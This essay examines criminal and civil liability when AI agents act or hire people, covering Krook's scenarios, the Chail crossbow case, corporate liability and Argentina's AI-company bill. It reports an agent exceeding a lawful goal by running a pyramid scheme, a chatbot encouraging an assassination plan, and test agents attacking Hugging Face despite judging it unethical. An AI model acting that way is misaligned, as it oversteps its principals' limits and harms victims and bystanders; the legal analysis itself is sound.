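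An anonymous referee whom List quotes suggests a way to extend vicarious liability to AI agents. Negligence law compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. A court could apply that test to an AI agent's conduct without asking what the agent was thinking, and make its owner pay damages if the conduct fell short.

The courier also needs to know whom to sue if he isn't paid. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on RentAHuman, points out that his contract must be with somebody. That could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account or the website itself.

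### Agents that hire people to commit crimes

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2026) considers an AI agent that exceeds a lawful instruction. A user tells the agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register a company and organise meetings. Krook thinks neither the user nor the developer is guilty, because the user never intended a crime and the developer didn't foresee one. The hired people are guilty only if they knew what they were helping with.

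In another of Krook's scenarios, the user is anonymous. He might hide behind a shell company or run a freely available model that requires no account. If nobody can find him or his instructions, nobody can tell whether he asked for the crime or the agent went wrong. The police may be able to identify only the people the agent hired.

Krook also imagines a user who sets several AI agents to work. These agents recruit more agents, which hire people. Each branch may hold only part of the plan, like the cells of a terrorist organisation. The agents may come from different companies, so it is hard to prove that the user or any one developer foresaw the result.

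In an example from JURIST, someone asks an AI agent to find out everything about another person's daily routine. The agent pays one stranger to check when the target leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to note which car is parked outside a house. None of the three knows that they are helping a stalker. The stalker knows what the work is for, so splitting it up protects the helpers more than it protects him.

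Krook adds two more scenarios, one with a user who deliberately commits a crime through an agent and one with a group of users. For each of the five scenarios, he asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired person would be liable. Of his 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no.

Krook concludes that the law needs reform, but this count exaggerates the gap. Five of the nine "no" answers are for the AI, which current law could not convict in any scenario. The law has a gap only if every human in a scenario escapes liability, and in every scenario the hired person is guilty if he knew enough. The anonymous user is also partly a problem of detection, because if he asked for the crime, he is guilty whether or not anybody finds him. This was presumably true of the Wagner contact who recruited Dylan Earl.

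Krook says that a user who asks an AI for one crime and gets a worse one can be liable if the user foresaw the worse crime as possible. He may be too confident about this, because he relies on a test from 1985 that the UK Supreme Court abandoned in its 2016 ruling on accomplices.

### The chatbot and the crossbow

A chatbot has already said things that might have led to criminal charges if a person had said them. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. The judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) describe his long conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on the Replika app about three weeks earlier.

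The Journal (2023) reported that when Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied "that's very wise" and said it thought he could do it. Five days later he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. He pleaded guilty to three offences, including an attempt to injure or alarm the sovereign. He received nine years in custody and another five on licence, according to obiterj (2023), a legal blog.

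A friend who had sent the same messages might well have been guilty too. Krook cites *Giannetto*, a 1990s case about a man whose wife was murdered, which gave the example of a husband who hears that somebody plans to kill his wife and answers "oh goody". That answer could be enough to make him an accomplice. It wouldn't help the friend that Chail had bought the crossbow before they met, because encouragement doesn't have to be the reason for a crime. The Queen was unharmed, but since the Serious Crime Act 2007, it has been an offence in English law to intentionally encourage a crime, even if nobody commits it.

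The friend's best defence would be that he didn't mean to encourage a killing. Chail called himself a "Sith", after the villains in *Star Wars*, and many people would have taken his messages for fantasy. The friend could also say that he had tried to talk Chail out of dying. The chatbot had told Chail that his purpose was to live, and Chail told police he gave himself up because he remembered this. His account may be self-serving, but it makes the chatbot's part in the crime harder to judge.

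Chail's chatbot had no intention, in the legal sense, to encourage anyone, and nothing suggests that its developers wanted to help an assassin. Unless the developers were careless, the case closely fits Himmelreich's definition, since a person who sent the same messages might have been guilty of encouragement, but here no one is responsible for it. This doesn't make Chail any less guilty, because only an accomplice's guilt is missing.

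### Holding users and developers liable

Krook proposes holding users strictly liable, regardless of intention or carelessness, when an AI agent's risks are common knowledge. He would also make it a crime to deliberately bypass an agent's safeguards, although he accepts that some researchers have good reasons to do so. He doubts that a person could approve every decision an agent makes, because there may be hundreds in a row.

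Krook takes part of his proposal from the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for harm even if he was careful. An AI agent might count as dangerous if it was known to break the law or had no safeguards. Krook admits that the rule might not help when an agent had never misbehaved before.

The Animals Act is about compensation, which is easier to justify here than punishment. The user who asked for lots of money chose to release the agent and would have kept its profits, so it seems fair for him to repay its victims. Sending him to prison for a pyramid scheme he never wanted would be much harder to justify.

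Krook recommends judging developers by "systems intentionality", an idea from Australian law that lets a court infer a company's state of mind from its policies and procedures. A company that released agents with hardly any testing could then count as reckless, even if no single employee was. He would also hold developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, on the model of chemical manufacturing.

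Developers are well placed to correct a fault that every copy of an agent shares. They have less control over a determined user, and Krook concedes that people can still get round safeguards after more than twenty years of research. Strict liability would therefore work partly as compulsory insurance, with developers paying for some harms they couldn't prevent and charging all their customers a little more.

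### A courier who knows almost nothing

Krook is less consistent about the people AI agents hire. In his introduction and conclusion, he proposes strict liability for them when the risks are common knowledge. In his section on them, he argues for a milder standard, under which they are accomplices only if they know the essential facts, though courts may come to expect them to take reasonable care. For example, someone asked by an AI agent to accept a huge transfer of money should find out more before agreeing.

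The milder rule is better. Suppose a courier earns £20 for delivering a sealed parcel, and one parcel in 2,000 contains stolen goods. If half of those deliveries led to a conviction that cost him £20,000 in fines and lost work, strict liability would cost him £5 per delivery on average. He couldn't reduce this by being careful, because he can't open the parcels. He could only charge more or stop working, and either would hurt honest customers.

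Economists who study the law often favour placing liability on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses this principle in relation to AI agents. The courier sees only an address and a price, but the executive can read the agent's messages, and the website that advertises the job can screen the listing.

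Strict liability for hired people might make them afraid to do odd jobs for strangers, which would make it harder for a criminal with an AI agent to recruit them. But workers on RentAHuman usually couldn't tell whether an AI had hired them, and a rule based on the well-known dangers of AI can't guide people who don't know they're dealing with one.

### Blaming the nearest human

The courier could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, protecting the system and the company behind it.

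One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually in conditions they had rarely practised for. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on them. Elish thought this drew attention away from an automated system that had left pilots with little practice and then handed them control in an emergency.

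In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car's software never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone instead of the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures, but nobody at the company who was responsible for them faced a criminal charge.

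A worker hired by an AI agent could be in a weaker position than Vasquez, who at least knew she was supervising a machine and could brake. Krook warns that when the user is anonymous, the authorities will have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. Strict liability would make that easy. The police could then treat the case as solved even though the person who set up the agent was still free to hire someone else.

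### Making somebody pay

Someone harmed by an AI agent may care more about compensation than a conviction. Gabison and Xian apply American civil law to such cases, treating the user as the principal. The user can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the job. An agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer watching than one that books a holiday.

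If the first agent hands part of the work to others, Gabison and Xian think courts are more likely to treat the user's failure as a failure to supervise. A user who exercises enough control may also be vicariously liable for what his agent does. He would then be liable even if he had chosen and supervised the agent well, though courts would first have to accept that software can be an agent in this sense.

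The victim could also sue the company that supplied the agent. If a court regards the agent as a product, the supplier will usually be strictly liable for a defect. If it regards the agent as a service, the victim must usually show that the supplier was careless. Gabison and Xian think that AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. This could make it harder for victims to win compensation from suppliers as agents become harder to control. A court may avoid that result by inferring carelessness from the harm itself when a system is too complicated for the victim to explain what went wrong.

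When agents from several companies are involved, it may be impossible to tell whose agent did the damage. American courts can then make each company liable for the full amount, which lawyers call joint and several liability. Suppose three companies' agents together cause a loss of $90,000, and two of the companies are bankrupt. The victim can collect all $90,000 from the third, even if its agent did very little. This is hard on the third company, but otherwise the loss would fall on the victim, who did nothing to cause it. Gabison and Xian advise companies to agree in advance, by contract, how to share the cost.

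Gabison and Xian didn't expect systems of a hundred or more agents to become widespread soon. The attack on Hugging Face involved several times that many agents, although it happened during a test. OpenAI had built the agents and was using them, so it was easy to find a company to hold responsible.

### Agents without an owner

An AI agent is "untethered" if nobody can trace its actions to a person or organisation that is legally accountable for them. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* introduces an essay on the subject, co-written by Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard. Some people set agents free on purpose. An agent may also become untethered because its owner dies or lives in a country such as North Korea, where foreign courts can't reach him, or because its owner on paper is a shell company with no money for victims to claim.

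The essay discusses requiring such agents to hold capital, so that they would at least have money to lose. This responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asked how anyone could hold an AI accountable if it has no money and no body to put in prison.

Suppose each agent had to deposit $100,000. A victim who lost $20,000 could recover all of it, but one who lost $1 million would get only a tenth back. The deposit might also discourage an agent from breaking the law, but only if losing the money would interfere with its goals. That could often be true, since an agent needs money to pay for computing power.

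Enforcement is the main difficulty, because an untraceable agent is unlikely to pay a deposit just because the law requires one. The rule would have to apply to the banks, websites and companies that deal with agents, since courts can punish them. Even then, an agent that passed itself off as human could avoid the deposit.

### Argentina's companies without employees

In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, submitted a bill to create a legal category for AI-operated companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In the Financial Times he called such a company a "non-human corporation". The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* quotes him as writing that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". He also argued that these companies couldn't exist without limited liability, which normally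 means a company's owners don't have to pay its debts.

The bill is more cautious than the article. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* explains that the bill would allow an "automated company" to operate without employees, but a human administrator would have to oversee it. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. The company would be liable for any damage its AI caused. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said such companies already exist in some forms, like supermarkets without cashiers.

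Pessarini reported in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* that the bill was still in committee on 27 September 2026. The bill draws on a paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the head of a satellite company, who also proposed compulsory insurance, an off switch and a committee of people who would share liability. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI expert, complained that the bill doesn't specify these safeguards. Without them, the administrator could become a moral crumple zone, required to supervise far more decisions than one person could read.

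Harari objected in the Financial Times that no one knows what sanctions could control an AI chief executive. He argued that bankruptcy would be like death for it, so it would presumably do anything to avoid it. This worry conflicts with his other one, that an AI has nothing to lose. If an AI cared that much about bankruptcy, large fines would influence it strongly. But it might hide its crimes, as human executives sometimes do, instead of giving them up.

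Some American states have passed laws barring AI from legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent an AI from owning property or managing a company.

A law that only denies personhood to AI would not stop an AI from acting through a company, which is already a legal person. In 1986, according to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a "personless corporation" that replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and finally buys back all its own shares. He argued that nothing in corporate law would prevent this. An AI that controlled such a company could own property and sign contracts in the company's name, so Ohio's ban on AI managers addresses the problem more directly than a ban on AI personhood.

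### Could an AI be responsible?

The law once had a similar gap for companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the manslaughter prosecution failed, partly because no one senior enough was guilty. List argues that the law could have avoided this gap by holding the company itself responsible. In 2007 Britain created an offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how a company's senior managers organised its activities and doesn't require any of them to be personally guilty.

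List thinks an AI could be responsible in the same way if it met three conditions. It would have to be able to judge right from wrong and act on its judgements, have the information it needed to make them, and control its own choices. He doesn't argue that an AI must be responsible simply because nobody else is. A hurricane can do terrible damage without anyone or anything being responsible for it.

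The first condition is hard to apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face despite recognising that it was unethical. A person who did that would be responsible, because he could have acted on his judgement. It isn't clear whether the agents could have done so, or whether they had only learned to say that such things are unethical.

Even if an AI were responsible for a harm, it might be impossible to punish. Krook points out that if the authorities banned one copy of an agent, its user could start another. If they banned the whole model, they would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong. A fine works on a company partly because its shareholders lose money and can replace the managers, but an AI has no shareholders of its own.

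List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, could be held responsible, with insurance or other assets to pay for any harm. If that proved unrealistic, its owners or operators could be strictly liable. Neither approach relies on punishing machines. List's proposal complements the one in *Law-Following AI* to test agents before giving them sensitive roles, because insurance can pay for harms that testing doesn't prevent.

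In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their own machines. List replies that an AI's legal personality needn't excuse its makers, just as a company's doesn't excuse its directors. He is right that the makers could still be to blame, but if the AI were liable instead of its owners, and they had given it very little money, its victims could win in court and still get almost nothing.
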